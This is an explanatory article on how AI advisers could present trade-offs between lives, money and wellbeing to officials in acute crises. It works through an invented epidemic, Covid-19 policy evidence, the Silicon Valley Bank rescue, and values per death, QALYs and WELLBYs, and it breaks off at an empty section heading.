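# How AI advisers should present trade-offs between competing harms in acute crises

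## What officials ask of an AI adviser in a crisis

In an emergency, governments often have to choose between actions that harm different people in different ways. Closing workplaces during an epidemic spares some people an infection but costs others their income. Evacuating a city before a storm gets most residents out of danger but exposes frail patients to the risks of travel, perhaps needlessly if the storm turns away. Officials make these choices within hours or days, usually with help from advisers, and AI systems have begun to do some of the advisers' work. Nobody has settled how AI or human advisers should present these choices to officials.

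### Advising, deciding and forecasting

An *AI adviser* is an AI system, usually built on a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to write new text). It informs officials, but most importantly, the officials keep the power to decide. In *Science and policy in extremis*, the philosopher Birch (2021) traces the saying "advisers advise and ministers decide", still popular in British government, to Margaret Thatcher.

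Engineers have their own terms for the same distinction, which appear in SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review by Europe's science academies for the European Commission. With a human "in the loop", the system offers analyses or recommendations, and a person must actively choose to act on them. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself within set bounds while a person watches, ready to override it. An AI adviser always has a human in the loop. But the review adds, from research on human control, that people have real control only to the extent that they can understand the advice and question it. An official who has ten minutes and signs whatever the system lists first has legally made the decision but has exercised hardly any control over it.

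Advising also differs from forecasting, although advice relies on forecasts. According to Google's own account, *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026), its AI models now predict river floods up to seven days ahead and cyclones up to 15 days ahead. A flood forecast gives the likely place and time of the flooding. To decide whether to evacuate a hospital on the river bank, someone also has to list the possible actions, estimate the consequences of each, and judge which consequences are worse. Unlike a forecaster, an adviser has to take part in this work.

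An *acute crisis* is an emergency in which delay does harm and a choice must be made before the main facts are settled. SAPEA describes emergencies as serious situations that recur with some regularity, so that professionals can prepare for them. It reserves the word "crisis" for severe threats to a society's values or functioning that call for an immediate response under deep uncertainty. A house fire is an emergency in this sense, because the fire service has a drill for it. Covid-19 was a crisis in its early months, when waiting for the facts was a choice that did harm. *SAGE advice and political decision-making* (Evans, 2021) argues that the wish for certainty made early action impossible in Britain, because the data that would have given certainty could not have arrived in time.

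Birch uses a narrower term, "in extremis", for a situation in which a significant fraction of a country's citizens are in immediate peril and no plan or procedure exists for managing the risk. An acute crisis can be smaller, such as an epidemic in one region or a run on a few banks, and it can happen even when the government has a plan.

The remaining term, *mixed judgement*, is Birch's own. It means a judgement that depends on values and also, sensitively, on scientific facts. His example comes from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the UK government in a crisis. In February 2020, SAGE called it "a political decision" whether to begin with strict measures and lift them gradually, or to begin with few and add more. Birch points out that the decision was only partly political. It depended on how bad it is to restrict people's liberty more than necessary and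 how bad it is to expose them to more risk than necessary, but also on which sequence of measures would do more to slow the virus, which is a question for epidemiologists.

In a London School of Economics blog post, Birch gives a purer example of a value judgement, which is how much economic cost a society should accept to save one life. No epidemiological finding could settle that. Most questions officials ask in a crisis involve both facts and values. Answering "Should we close the restaurants?" requires estimating the effect on transmission and weighing a restaurant worker's wages against a stranger's risk of death. The official who asks normally wants one answer.

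### What AI does in emergencies and policymaking now

Most present uses of AI in emergency management stop well short of a question like that one. The list in SAPEA's review includes:

- early warning, such as the prediction of wildfires and floods;
- damage assessment from satellite and drone images;
- filtering and summarising reports and social media;
- planning evacuation routes and scheduling resources;
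- drafting situation reports and answering the public through chatbots.

According to SAPEA's review, AI does best at well-defined, data-rich tasks that recur often. The review also notes that language models are increasingly used as a "co-pilot" for crisis decisions, for instance in crisis communication or resource allocation. It reports little about how well this works, because the literature on language models in crises was still sparse at the time and the working group relied on findings about language models in general.

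One of its case studies, from a disaster response in Nepal, is closer to advice. Responders from the relief organisation Rescue Global, short of time, had AI systems produce their first plans, which they then refined. They also used the systems to check whether the assumptions behind a plan still held. This freed them to try several scenarios. But everyone involved had the same goal, which was to reach as many survivors as possible.

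Findings from the United States are similar. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews that the policy programme Aspen Digital held between December 2025 and March 2026 with 49 people from 37 organisations, including state, county and city emergency managers. The study was not a statistical survey, and its participants came from organisations interested enough to attend, so it is better evidence of what people want from AI than of how many use it. Participants already used language models for research, note-taking, translation and summaries, and for drafting action plans and training exercises. Their most persistent difficulty was keeping track of events. One rural manager described having to "filter through a lot of white noise" to find what mattered.

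Participants then named 40 promising uses for AI. The most popular was prediction to support decisions, such as projecting the knock-on effects of a disaster. The list does not include weighing one harm against another, though identifying triggers for action and matching needs with resources come close. But a trigger only makes sense once somebody has decided what the plan is for, and somebody has to rank needs before they can be matched with scarce resources.

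*Survey* (Carey, 2026), which polled 740 US emergency communications professionals, found that 42% of 911 call centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents thought it should start with routine work such as transcribing calls and translating. *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (Texas A&M University, 2026) describes a system that sorts disaster, weather and humanitarian reports so that emergency staff can find what they need.

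Outside emergencies, policymakers use AI mostly for reading and drafting. A 2023 commentary in *Nature*, summarised in CSET's *AI tools as science policy advisers*, identified synthesising evidence and drafting policy briefs as two tasks for language models in science advice. Those are still the tasks that people build for and test. The benchmark *Sci2Pol* (2025) tests models on 18 kinds of task involved in turning a research paper into a policy brief, using 85 pairs of papers and expert-written briefs as its standard. In Whitehall, the Institute for Government found officials using one tool to summarise policy documents and another to group responses to public consultations.

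The United Arab Emirates has gone further. In June 2025 its government announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). In September 2026 the cabinet adopted a system of 32 specialised AI advisors. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* says they analyse policies and legislation, assess their impact and "put forward recommendations", which makes them AI advisers in the full sense. But work on policies and legislation is mostly slower than crisis work, and a minister can send a paper back and ask for another.

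Campbell (2026) makes the fullest case for AI advice to politicians in acute crises, in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, a viewpoint article about the United States. She observes that in a large or highly visible health emergency, elected officials such as state governors take over decisions that experts would normally make, sometimes because the officials will get the political blame and sometimes because only they have the legal powers. Many have no training in public health. They face a severe shortage of information, many people demanding action, and a "tug-of-war" between health and other aims such as economic stability. Campbell thinks AI could help them consider their options systematically and carry out "tradeoff analyses", always as support for a human decision.

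In her worked example, however, a state health department uses a model to forecast the need for hospital beds two to four weeks ahead during an influenza season. The model predicts a shortage of intensive care in the north, and officials open extra capacity and transfer patients. Later a more severe strain appears, the model underestimates demand, and human reviewers catch the error within 48 hours. The example is a sensible illustration of how to supervise a model, but everyone in it agrees on the aim of having enough beds, and the governor never has to decide whose needs will go unmet.

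SAPEA's working group says officials should not refer morally hard decisions and trade-offs to an AI tool at all. It argues that AI cannot adequately represent the values at stake, because they are abstract and hard to formalise, and that AI cannot take part in the democratic deliberation through which people negotiate conflicts of value. The group also doubts that AI has a mandate to make, or even support, decisions with such consequences.

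How well a model can represent people's values depends on its capability, and models have improved a great deal since the group wrote in 2025. But no improvement would give a model a mandate. Epidemiologists don't have one either, since nobody elected them, yet ministers still ask them what to do. The lack of a mandate is therefore a strong argument against letting an AI system decide, and it has some force against letting one recommend. It has much less force against letting a system set out each option's downsides and whom it would hurt.

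Some of Greenberg and Anderson's participants said that they or their staff already used language models through personal accounts, without official approval. Someone who has spent the night using a model to summarise situation reports can easily go on to ask it whether to close the schools. The model will produce some reply, and both its developers and the government that uses it have an interest in what kind of reply that is.

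### An invented epidemic

In a fictional example, an infection is spreading, and the regional government must choose between light measures, targeted closures and a full six-week closure. Its advisers think the epidemic will probably be mild, with a one-in-four chance that it will be severe.

| Option (invented figures) | Cost | Deaths if mild (75% likely) | Deaths if severe (25% likely) | Expected deaths |
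|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: light measures | £0.5bn | 3,000 | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| B: targeted closures | £2bn | 2,000 | 8,000 | 3,500 |
| C: full closure for six weeks | £6bn | 1,200 | 4,400 | 2,000 |

*Expected deaths* are the average of the possible death tolls, weighted by their probabilities. Option A has a 75% chance of about 3,000 deaths and a 25% chance of about 15,000, so its expected deaths are 2,250 plus 3,750, or 6,000. The region's actual toll under option A would be close to 3,000 or 15,000, not 6,000. The average is a way to compare options before anyone knows which toll will occur.

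Suppose the head of the regional government gives this table to an AI adviser and asks what to do. Should the adviser recommend an option, and if so, which one? B costs £1.5bn more than A, with 2,500 fewer expected deaths. C costs £4bn more than B, with 1,500 fewer expected deaths. No option is both cheaper and safer than another, so the adviser cannot rule any out by arithmetic alone.

It also matters who recommends an option, because a minister must face the voters and an AI system that a company trained and a ministry bought does not. If the government follows the system's recommendation, it may be hard to establish afterwards who made the mixed judgement on behalf of the whole region.

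The answer also depends on values. Choosing between B and C means deciding whether preventing 1,500 expected deaths is worth £4bn and whatever else that money could have done, even if no one in the room would put it that way. The table doesn't show who would die or who would lose their work, and many people would want to know both before choosing.

Officials also need to know how confident the adviser can be. The 25% is an estimate from the early days of an outbreak, and it matters because C saves 800 more lives than B if the course is mild and 3,600 more if it is severe. Even the final death count may not show who was right, because a region that chose A and had a mild course would lose 3,000 people, while one that chose C and had a severe course would lose 4,400.

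## When lives and livelihoods really compete

In the epidemic example, the government can reduce deaths only by accepting a higher cost. Other choices can wrongly seem to involve the same trade-off because someone has left out a better option or blamed one option for losses that would have happened anyway. An adviser should check for both mistakes before telling an official that lives and livelihoods compete.

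### Dominated options

A *trade-off* between harms exists when no option is at least as good as all the others on every harm. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every harm and better on at least one. People who care only about the listed harms have no reason to pick a dominated option, however they weigh money against life, so an adviser can remove it without deciding for them how to weigh the two. The remaining options are the *undominated set*, which economists call the Pareto frontier.

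Suppose someone now proposes an option D for the region, which is fast testing with sick pay for people who have to isolate.

| Option (invented figures) | Cost | Deaths if mild | Deaths if severe | Expected deaths | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: light measures | £0.5bn | 3,000 | 15,000 | 6,000 | No |
| B: targeted closures | £2bn | 2,000 | 8,000 | 3,500 | Yes, by D |
| C: full closure for six weeks | £6bn | 1,200 | 4,400 | 2,000 | No |
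| D: fast testing | £1.5bn | 1,800 | 7,000 | 3,100 | No |

D is cheaper than B and leads to fewer deaths whether the epidemic is mild or severe, so B drops out. If the health minister had been pressing for B while the finance minister objected to its price, they might have thought they disagreed about the worth of a life. With D on the list, neither has a reason to argue about B. They may still disagree about A, since D costs £1bn more than A, with 2,900 fewer expected deaths. D also weakens the case for C. Choosing C over B meant paying £4bn more for 1,500 fewer expected deaths, but choosing C over D means paying £4.5bn more for 1,100 fewer.

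An option can easily seem dominant when it isn't. Averages can hide a bad case. If D led to 1,500 deaths in a mild epidemic and 9,000 in a severe one, its expected deaths (3,375) would still be below B's, but it would be worse than B in the severe epidemic, and a cautious official could reasonably prefer B. The result also depends on which harms the table includes. If it had a column for intrusion on privacy, D might do worse than B on that measure, and would then no longer dominate B. D also has to be available in time. If the region's laboratories need two months to prepare, the government can choose only among A, B and C.

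Economists made an argument of this kind to the British government in June 2020. Clare Lombardelli, then chief economic adviser at the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, described their pitch in an email after a seminar at 10 Downing Street: better-designed restrictions could control the virus equally well at a lower economic cost. The email came up in evidence in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 06 November 2023* (2023). (The Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, is the official investigation into how the UK handled the pandemic.)

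Two months later the government came close to choosing a dominated option. Its Eat Out to Help Out scheme subsidised meals in cafes, pubs and restaurants during August 2020, but not takeaway food from the same businesses. In *Economic policy during Covid-19*, an expert report for the Inquiry, Joyce (2025) points out that a takeaway subsidy would also have stimulated demand, with less risk of infection. The scheme makes sense only given its further aim of getting people back into the habit of eating out. Joyce finds that aim hard to understand if economic policymakers expected another wave. Lombardelli knew of no scientist the government had consulted about the scheme.

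### How much of the loss came from closures

The phrase "lives against livelihoods" suggests that closures destroy livelihoods and staying open protects them. In spring 2020, American shops emptied around the time states and counties told people to stay home, so it was natural to blame the orders.

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tested this in *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, using location data from about 45 million mobile phones to count visits to 2.25 million businesses between March and mid-May. Visits fell by 60%. The outbreaks that frightened customers also led officials to issue orders, so simply comparing places with and without orders would wrongly attribute most of that fall to the orders. Goolsbee and Syverson instead compared businesses in the same commuting area in the same week, on opposite sides of a county or state border. In the Quad Cities area, for example, Moline and Rock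 Island in Illinois were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf in neighbouring Iowa were not.

Visits fell on both sides of such borders. The orders explained only about 7 of the 60 percentage points by which visits fell. Visits also fell further where more people had died locally, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry, as one would expect if they were afraid of infection. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by about 7%, roughly as much as the orders had reduced them.

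Other comparisons support the same conclusion. *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending* (Andersen, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) used bank records to compare Denmark, which closed many businesses, with Sweden, which kept most open. Spending fell by about 29% in Denmark and 25% in Sweden. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* describes an American study that found no significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had closed their schools and states that had not.

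But some studies found that closures harmed the economy. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2020), in *The Cost of the Covid-19 Crisis*, surveyed more than 10,000 Americans and compared counties by when they locked down. They concluded that lockdowns could account for much of the fall in employment and consumer spending. People in counties that locked down earlier expected unemployment over the following year to be 13 percentage points higher.

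The studies' designs may explain part of the disagreement. Counties that locked down early often had worse outbreaks, so a comparison by date may mistake the effect of fear for the effect of the order. A comparison across a border may instead miss part of the order's effect. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* notes that households may take a lockdown as a sign that the outbreak is severe. If an order in Illinois frightens people in Iowa, businesses in both states lose customers and the border comparison misses that effect. Goolsbee and Syverson also measured visits rather than spending, and they left out factories. Their evidence is good enough to reject the idea that orders caused most of the early fall in American shopping, but not to estimate the full cost of a national lockdown in another country. Writing five years later, Joyce did not try to separate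 the effects of the pandemic from those of the restrictions, which were still "very difficult to separate".

An order that hardly changes what people do can hardly change how much they infect each other, unless it stops the riskiest contacts. So an adviser cannot say that closures do little economic damage because people would stay at home anyway, and then credit closures with the whole fall in infections. Some American studies did find large health effects. One cited in *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery* found that new cases fell by 37% within 15 days of a county's lockdown. Syverson himself sees a case for restrictions because, as he explains in Chicago Booth's *Algorithms and AI Can Make Hiring More Diverse*, people take only as much care as is worthwhile for themselves and do not fully count the risk they pose to others.

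In the epidemic example, the £6bn cost of option C must therefore include only the loss that the closure adds to what fear of infection would cost the region anyway. If the figure were instead the whole fall in the region's income over the six weeks, much of that loss might also happen under option A, and the table would greatly exaggerate the cost of closing.

### Separate advice on health and the economy

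British ministers needed at least a rough estimate of that added loss in 2020. SAGE and its modelling group did not cover economics, which was the Treasury's job. The Treasury told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that it supplied economic advice and that the prime minister and cabinet considered this alongside SAGE's papers. But according to the Inquiry's report on how the UK's governments made decisions, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), there was no economic equivalent of SAGE, and the Treasury did not estimate the total cost of a lockdown or the cost of going without one.

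In September 2020 ministers considered a "circuit breaker", a lockdown of two to three weeks. Treasury officials advised the chancellor to "push back strongly" and warned of severe economic effects, but their paper did not analyse what would happen to the economy if infections kept rising without a circuit breaker. The next month Boris Johnson, the prime minister, was still writing "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

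Lombardelli's defence is that nobody could have produced a reliable figure. Estimating what a lockdown costs requires knowing how the virus and the public would have behaved without it. She also told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Treasury advice regularly stressed the damage the virus itself was doing to the economy. Both points are reasonable, but an adviser who cannot estimate the cost of either option should say so for both.

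One possible remedy was a joint model of the epidemic and the economy, often called an "epi-macro" model. Epidemic models usually ignore how people change their spending as infections rise, and economic models usually ignore how spending in restaurants spreads disease. In a joint model, rising infections keep people at home, which reduces trade and also slows the epidemic. In an article for the Economics Observatory, economists criticised the Treasury for rejecting such models as too sensitive to their assumptions. They argued that officials who reject a formal model still rely on assumptions about how the epidemic and the economy interact, but those assumptions are harder for others to check. They think even a crude joint model could have prevented the late lockdowns and Eat Out to Help Out.

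Later testimony changed part of this account. Lombardelli said that the Treasury did build and use joint models, but that they were not much help in deciding which restrictions to impose and when. Robert Harrison, who led the analysis team in the government's Covid-19 Taskforce from October 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he learned only while preparing his evidence that the Treasury had developed a joint model in the summer of 2020. He said he had never seen a joint model robust enough to support decisions, but would have expected the Treasury to share its model so that epidemiologists could check the epidemic half.

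Harrison had come from national security, where the Joint Intelligence Committee combines evidence into a single assessment for ministers. He remembered asking colleagues what the domestic equivalent was, and there wasn't one. Departments brought their own analysis to meetings, and ministers under great time pressure had to work out whose was right while also deciding what to do.

His team began to produce shared assessments that winter, and he thought the results were much better by February 2021, when the government published its plan for leaving lockdown. James Benford, who ran the Treasury's economics group, agreed. He blamed the earlier mistrust between health officials and economists on the lack of a structure that brought them together. He would have put economists into SAGE instead of setting up a second SAGE for economics. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19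 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) says that the government's crisis handbook, updated in 2025, now gives more detail on how to consider technical advice, including advice on economic factors.

An AI adviser could read the health and economic papers together in minutes, but only if departments provide them with the underlying calculations. In late 2021 the Treasury estimated that compulsory working from home could cost the economy an additional £11bn to £18bn a year. The Treasury would not show Harrison how it had reached that figure, so he removed the estimate from his team's briefing. An AI adviser that repeated such a number in a neat table would make it look better supported than it was.

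### Did the Inquiry weigh the harms?

Some critics accuse the Inquiry itself of looking at only one side. The economist David Paton, writing in UnHerd (2025), complains that Hallett concedes lockdowns did immense harm but never weighs this against their benefits. He says several peer-reviewed cost-benefit studies exist and overwhelmingly find costs far above any plausible benefit. He quotes the Canadian economist Douglas Allen, who ranks lockdown among the greatest peacetime policy failures. Paton also disputes the benefits. The Inquiry's report says that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000, but he cites a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average.

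The Inquiry rejects the claim that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 was wrong. According to its summary, reprinted in NEN's *COVID verdict*, all four UK governments had clear advice to lock down, and the loss of life without a lockdown would have been unacceptable. It adds that the governments were in this position only because they had failed to act promptly. Hallett says decision-makers must balance the health benefits of restrictions against the social and economic harm, but she also notes that lockdowns might shorten a pandemic and so reduce the total harm it causes.

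Paton is right that calling a loss of life "unacceptable" does not weigh it against economic loss. It is a mixed judgement, and the reader cannot tell how large an economic loss would have changed it. But the studies he prefers cannot settle the trade-off on their own. Any cost-benefit study of lockdowns depends on estimates of how many deaths the orders prevented and how much of the economic loss they caused, and economists still disagree about both. An adviser should give a range for each number and say which option each end would favour.

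If acting early would have led to fewer deaths and a shorter closure, as the Inquiry argues and the Economics Observatory's economists also believe, then the late lockdown was a dominated option, worse on both counts. It would also mean that the government faced a harsh trade-off in late March partly because it had missed the chance to take a better option. Paton also denies that acting earlier would have been better, citing a study in which countries that locked down earlier did not have fewer excess deaths.

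### Silicon Valley Bank

Officials in a financial crisis have to decide who gets hurt, often over a weekend, though they rarely have to weigh deaths directly against money. US federal insurance covers deposits only up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, and about 94% of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology start-ups, were uninsured. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8bn on the sale of bonds. According to the Federal Reserve's review, customers withdrew more than $40bn on Thursday, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100bn on Friday. Regulators closed the bank on Friday morning.

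The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) first announced the usual procedure. Customers would have their insured money by Monday. Those with deposits above the insured limit would get part of the excess within a week, and further payments as the FDIC sold the bank's assets.

The harms of this plan would have come quickly. Within days, start-ups with their cash in the bank might have been unable to pay their staff, even if they later recovered most of the money. Customers with large deposits at other regional banks might have rushed to withdraw them on Monday morning. Signature Bank in New York had already suffered a similar run, and regulators closed it on the Sunday.

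Protecting everyone would do harm more slowly. The insurance fund would take a loss, which other banks would have to cover. Businesses with large deposits would also have less reason to care whether their bank was taking risks if they expected the government to rescue them again. Economists call this *moral hazard*, and it could make later bank failures more likely or more expensive.

On the Sunday evening, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that depositors at both banks could withdraw all their money on Monday, but that shareholders would not be protected. In November 2023 the FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured depositors had cost about $16bn, which it recovered through a special charge on larger banks. Nobody has a comparable figure for the moral hazard the decision added, or for the bank runs it may have prevented.

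An adviser who looked only at the following week would have favoured the rescue, because nearly all the harm of refusing it would have come then, while one who looked only at the insurance fund would have opposed it. The officials could also have paid uninsured depositors most of their money on Monday and left the remainder at risk. Start-ups could then have paid their staff, and large depositors would still have had some reason to be careful. But customers of other banks would have seen people like themselves lose money, and might have rushed to withdraw their deposits anyway. No option was better than either of the others in every respect, so the officials had a real trade-off to settle before Monday.

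### What to state beside each option

Every figure needs a time horizon. When the Treasury's estimate for working from home leaked, the press coverage left out that it was a cost *per year*. The period can also change which option looks best. The UK's furlough scheme at first paid 80% of the wages of employees whose employers had sent them home. Joyce argues that preserving jobs in this way makes more sense in a three-month crisis than in an 18-month one, because over time it holds more people in jobs they would otherwise have left for better ones. He also cites evidence that a spell of unemployment can damage someone's career for many years, and that Long Covid was still affecting the labour market in 2022. A count that stops after six weeks leaves out both harms. For option C, the adviser should also say what happens in week seven, since a rise in infections after reopening could mean paying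 for a second closure.

*Indirect deaths* are deaths caused by the crisis or the response to it, rather than by the infection itself. Joyce notes that recessions harm people's health in the short and long term, so a closure that deepens a recession may cause deaths that no count of infections would show. An uncontrolled epidemic also causes indirect deaths. Hallett's report opens with accounts from bereaved families, including one from a woman whose mother was too afraid of catching Covid to go to hospital and died the next day. In a severe epidemic under option A, hospitals might have no room for people with heart attacks. An adviser that counts indirect deaths for only one of options A and C biases the comparison.

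The adviser also has to say who bears each harm, because a total can hide large losses to some groups. In Goolsbee and Syverson's data, the orders had little effect on the total number of visits but moved customers from restaurants and bars to grocers, which did not help waiters. Joyce reports that social distancing, whether voluntary or compulsory, hit low earners, young workers and some ethnic minorities hardest, and that many of them had few savings. People on middle and higher incomes faced a different risk, because British unemployment benefits would have replaced little of their pay while their mortgages stayed the same.

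Governments can partly choose who bears the economic losses. The furlough scheme, which cost about £70bn, moved much of the loss from workers to taxpayers. An adviser should therefore present option C with and without wage support as two separate options, and say how much workers, employers and taxpayers would lose under each.

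## Putting deaths and economic losses on one scale

If the region's laboratories cannot offer fast testing in time, the government is left with options A, B and C, none of which dominates another. To rank them, somebody has to decide how much it is worth spending to prevent a death.

### The switching values in the epidemic

Moving from A to B costs an extra £1.5bn and prevents 2,500 expected deaths, or £600,000 per death prevented. Moving from B to C costs a further £4bn and prevents another 1,500, or about £2.67m per death prevented. Someone who would spend at most £400,000 to prevent one death should therefore choose A, someone who would spend at most £1m should choose B, and someone who would spend at most £5m should choose C.

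A *switching value* is the value of an uncertain or disputed input at which the preferred option changes. The disputed input here is the worth of preventing one death. If we call it *v*, the total loss under each option is its cost plus its expected deaths multiplied by *v*:

- A: £0.5bn + 6,000*v*
- B: £2bn + 3,500*v*
- C: £6bn + 2,000*v*

A and B come out equal when *v* is £0.6m, and B and C when it is about £2.67m.

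The adviser has to compare each option with the next cheapest one that has not been ruled out. Comparing C directly with A can mislead. C costs £5.5bn more than A and prevents 4,000 more deaths, or £1.375m per death prevented, so an official who would pay £1.5m to prevent a death might conclude that C is worth it. At that value, C's total loss is £9bn and A's is £9.5bn, but B's is only £7.25bn.

Switching values also depend on which options exist. If fast testing (option D) were available, the move from A to D would cost about £345,000 per death prevented, and the move from D to C about £4.1m. Anyone whose value of *v* lay between those figures would choose D.

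### What people pay for a little more safety

The best-known figure for *v* is the *value of a statistical life*, the sum a society is assumed to be willing to spend on small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. British officials call it the value of a prevented fatality. Economists estimate it from what people give up to be slightly safer.

Wages are one source of evidence. Suppose two building jobs are alike, except that one kills an extra 1 worker in 10,000 each year and pays £200 a year more. Ten thousand workers in the riskier job together earn an extra £2m a year, and on average one more of them dies, which puts the value of a life at £2m. Economists call this life "statistical" because no worker agreed to die for £2m and nobody knew in advance who would die.

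Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists compare large numbers of workers and adjust for things like skill and industry. They also have to assume that the workers knew the risks and had other jobs to choose from.

The alternative is to ask people what they would pay. If they would pay £20 on average to cut their risk of dying on the road by 1 in 100,000, the value is again £2m. But if they offer the same £20 for a cut of 3 in 100,000, because both numbers sound small, the value falls to about £670,000. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to comparing policy options, warns that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent, and says evidence from behaviour is preferable where good evidence exists.

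American agencies have relied mainly on wage studies and British ones on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with later updates) puts the value at $14.2m for 2025, up from $9.1m for 2012. The department raises the figure each year for inflation and for growth in real incomes, reasoning that richer people will pay more for safety.

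British figures are much lower. In 2002 a transport minister told Parliament that his department valued each road death prevented at £1.14m, in 2000 prices (Hansard, 2002). By 2018 the department valued preventing a fatal accident at about £2m, according to Francis's letter to a transport trade journal, *£2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society* (2018). The Department for Transport publishes its current values in its *TAG data book* (2018), last updated in November 2026.

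*Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a value of £2,264,000 per death at work in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost and £570,000 is financial, mostly lost output. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A4.1 Social Impact Appraisal* lists similar parts for the road value: pain, grief and suffering; lost output; and medical costs. If the cost column in the epidemic table already included the work lost through deaths, an adviser should use only the human cost to avoid counting that loss twice, though option B is better with either figure.

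The gap between the two countries comes partly from incomes and partly from methods. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, by the transport research company TRL, reported that the willingness-to-pay method behind the British road value had not changed since 1997. In a reply to a parliamentary question, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Department for Transport has said that it is reviewing its values for life and health with other departments.

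### Counting years instead of deaths

Using a single value per death counts a death at 25 and a death at 90 as the same loss. A *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, is one year of life in full health, so counting QALYs gives more weight to deaths that take away more years. In an example from the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025), a policy that gives two people one extra year each at half of full health is worth one QALY.

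To score a state of health, researchers ask members of the public which aspects of health matter most to them. They use the responses to build a formula that turns a patient's questionnaire answers into a single number. NICE, the body that decides which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England should fund, is adopting a new version of this formula, so the same illness may soon get a different score.

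Suppose each person who dies in the epidemic would otherwise have lived ten more years at 80% of full health. Each death then means a loss of eight QALYs. British government departments value a QALY at £70,000 when they compare policies, so preventing one death is worth £560,000. That is just below the first switching value, so option A is better.

But the £70,000 is in 2020–21 prices, according to a Treasury minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025), while the costs in the epidemic table are in today's money. British prices have since risen by far more than the roughly 7% needed to push the value of eight QALYs above £600,000, so B is the better option. An adviser that did every multiplication correctly but forgot to adjust for inflation would therefore pick the wrong option by its own standard.

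The result also depends on how many QALYs are lost per death. At £70,000 per QALY and nine QALYs per death, each death is valued at £630,000, and B wins even in the old prices. C would win at that rate only if the average death meant a loss of about 38 QALYs or more, as it might in an epidemic that mostly killed young adults.

The NHS uses a lower figure. NICE raised its standard threshold for new medicines to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY from April 2026. At that rate, eight QALYs are worth £200,000 to £280,000, which favours A by a wide margin. At £35,000 each, the extra £4bn for option C would buy about 114,000 QALYs, whereas C saves only 12,000 more than B. This would be a strong argument against C if the £4bn were NHS money. But much of the cost of a closure is income lost by households and firms, which the government could not have spent on medicines.

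| Source of the value | Value per death prevented | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| NHS medicines threshold, 8 QALYs | £0.2m to £0.28m | A |
| UK policy value, 8 QALYs, 2020–21 prices | £0.56m | A |
| The same in today's prices | Above £0.6m | B |
| UK value for a death at work | £2.264m | B |
| US transport value | $14.2m | C |

C is the better option on the US figure at any plausible exchange rate, because the figure would fall below £2.67m only if a pound were worth more than $5. A British government has little reason to adopt the US figure, but it shows that choosing C is not eccentric.

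An AI adviser should look these figures up each time instead of relying on its training. The Regulatory Policy Committee's article gave the NICE threshold as £20,000 to £30,000, which was correct in 2025 and is now out of date. A language model's training data may well contain many more pages with the old figure than with the new one.

QALYs can also count illness among survivors, which a value per death leaves out. Suppose option A would leave 40,000 more people than B with an illness that lasts a year and takes away a fifth of their health. That is a loss of 8,000 QALYs, worth £0.56bn. Subtracting this from B's extra cost of £1.5bn lowers the first switching value to £376,000, so B beats A even in 2020–21 prices.

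### What wellbeing measures add

Six weeks of closure also harms people who stay healthy, for example by making them lonely. Neither deaths nor QALYs capture much of this. Britain has developed a measure that can, the *wellbeing year* or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. The OECD's *The WELLBY Well‑being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* describes how the Treasury expanded its guidance on wellbeing in 2020.

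Analysts ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, rather than how much a lockdown or a lost job has hurt them, and then look at how the answers vary with people's circumstances. HM Treasury cites the finding that unemployed people are less happy than employed people, by more than their lower income would explain. An adviser can add that extra unhappiness to the lost wages without counting the same harm twice.

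Suppose the region has 2 million residents, and that C lowers their life satisfaction by half a point more than B does, for six weeks. That is a loss of about 115,000 WELLBYs. If each of the 1,500 people saved lives ten more years with a life satisfaction of 7 out of 10, C gains 105,000. So C would do slightly more harm than good, even before counting the £4bn.

This result is fragile, however. If the closure lowered satisfaction by only a quarter of a point, C would come out well ahead. The sum leaves out the grief of bereaved families, which would count in C's favour. It also treats being dead as equal to a score of 0. Someone who thinks a life at 2 out of 10 is no better than death should count 50 WELLBYs per death instead of 70, which reduces the gain from C to 75,000. Wellbeing measures include harms that the other measures miss, but here they also make the answer depend on a guess that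 satisfaction falls by half a point and on a philosophical judgement about which score is equivalent to death.

### Everyday values in an emergency

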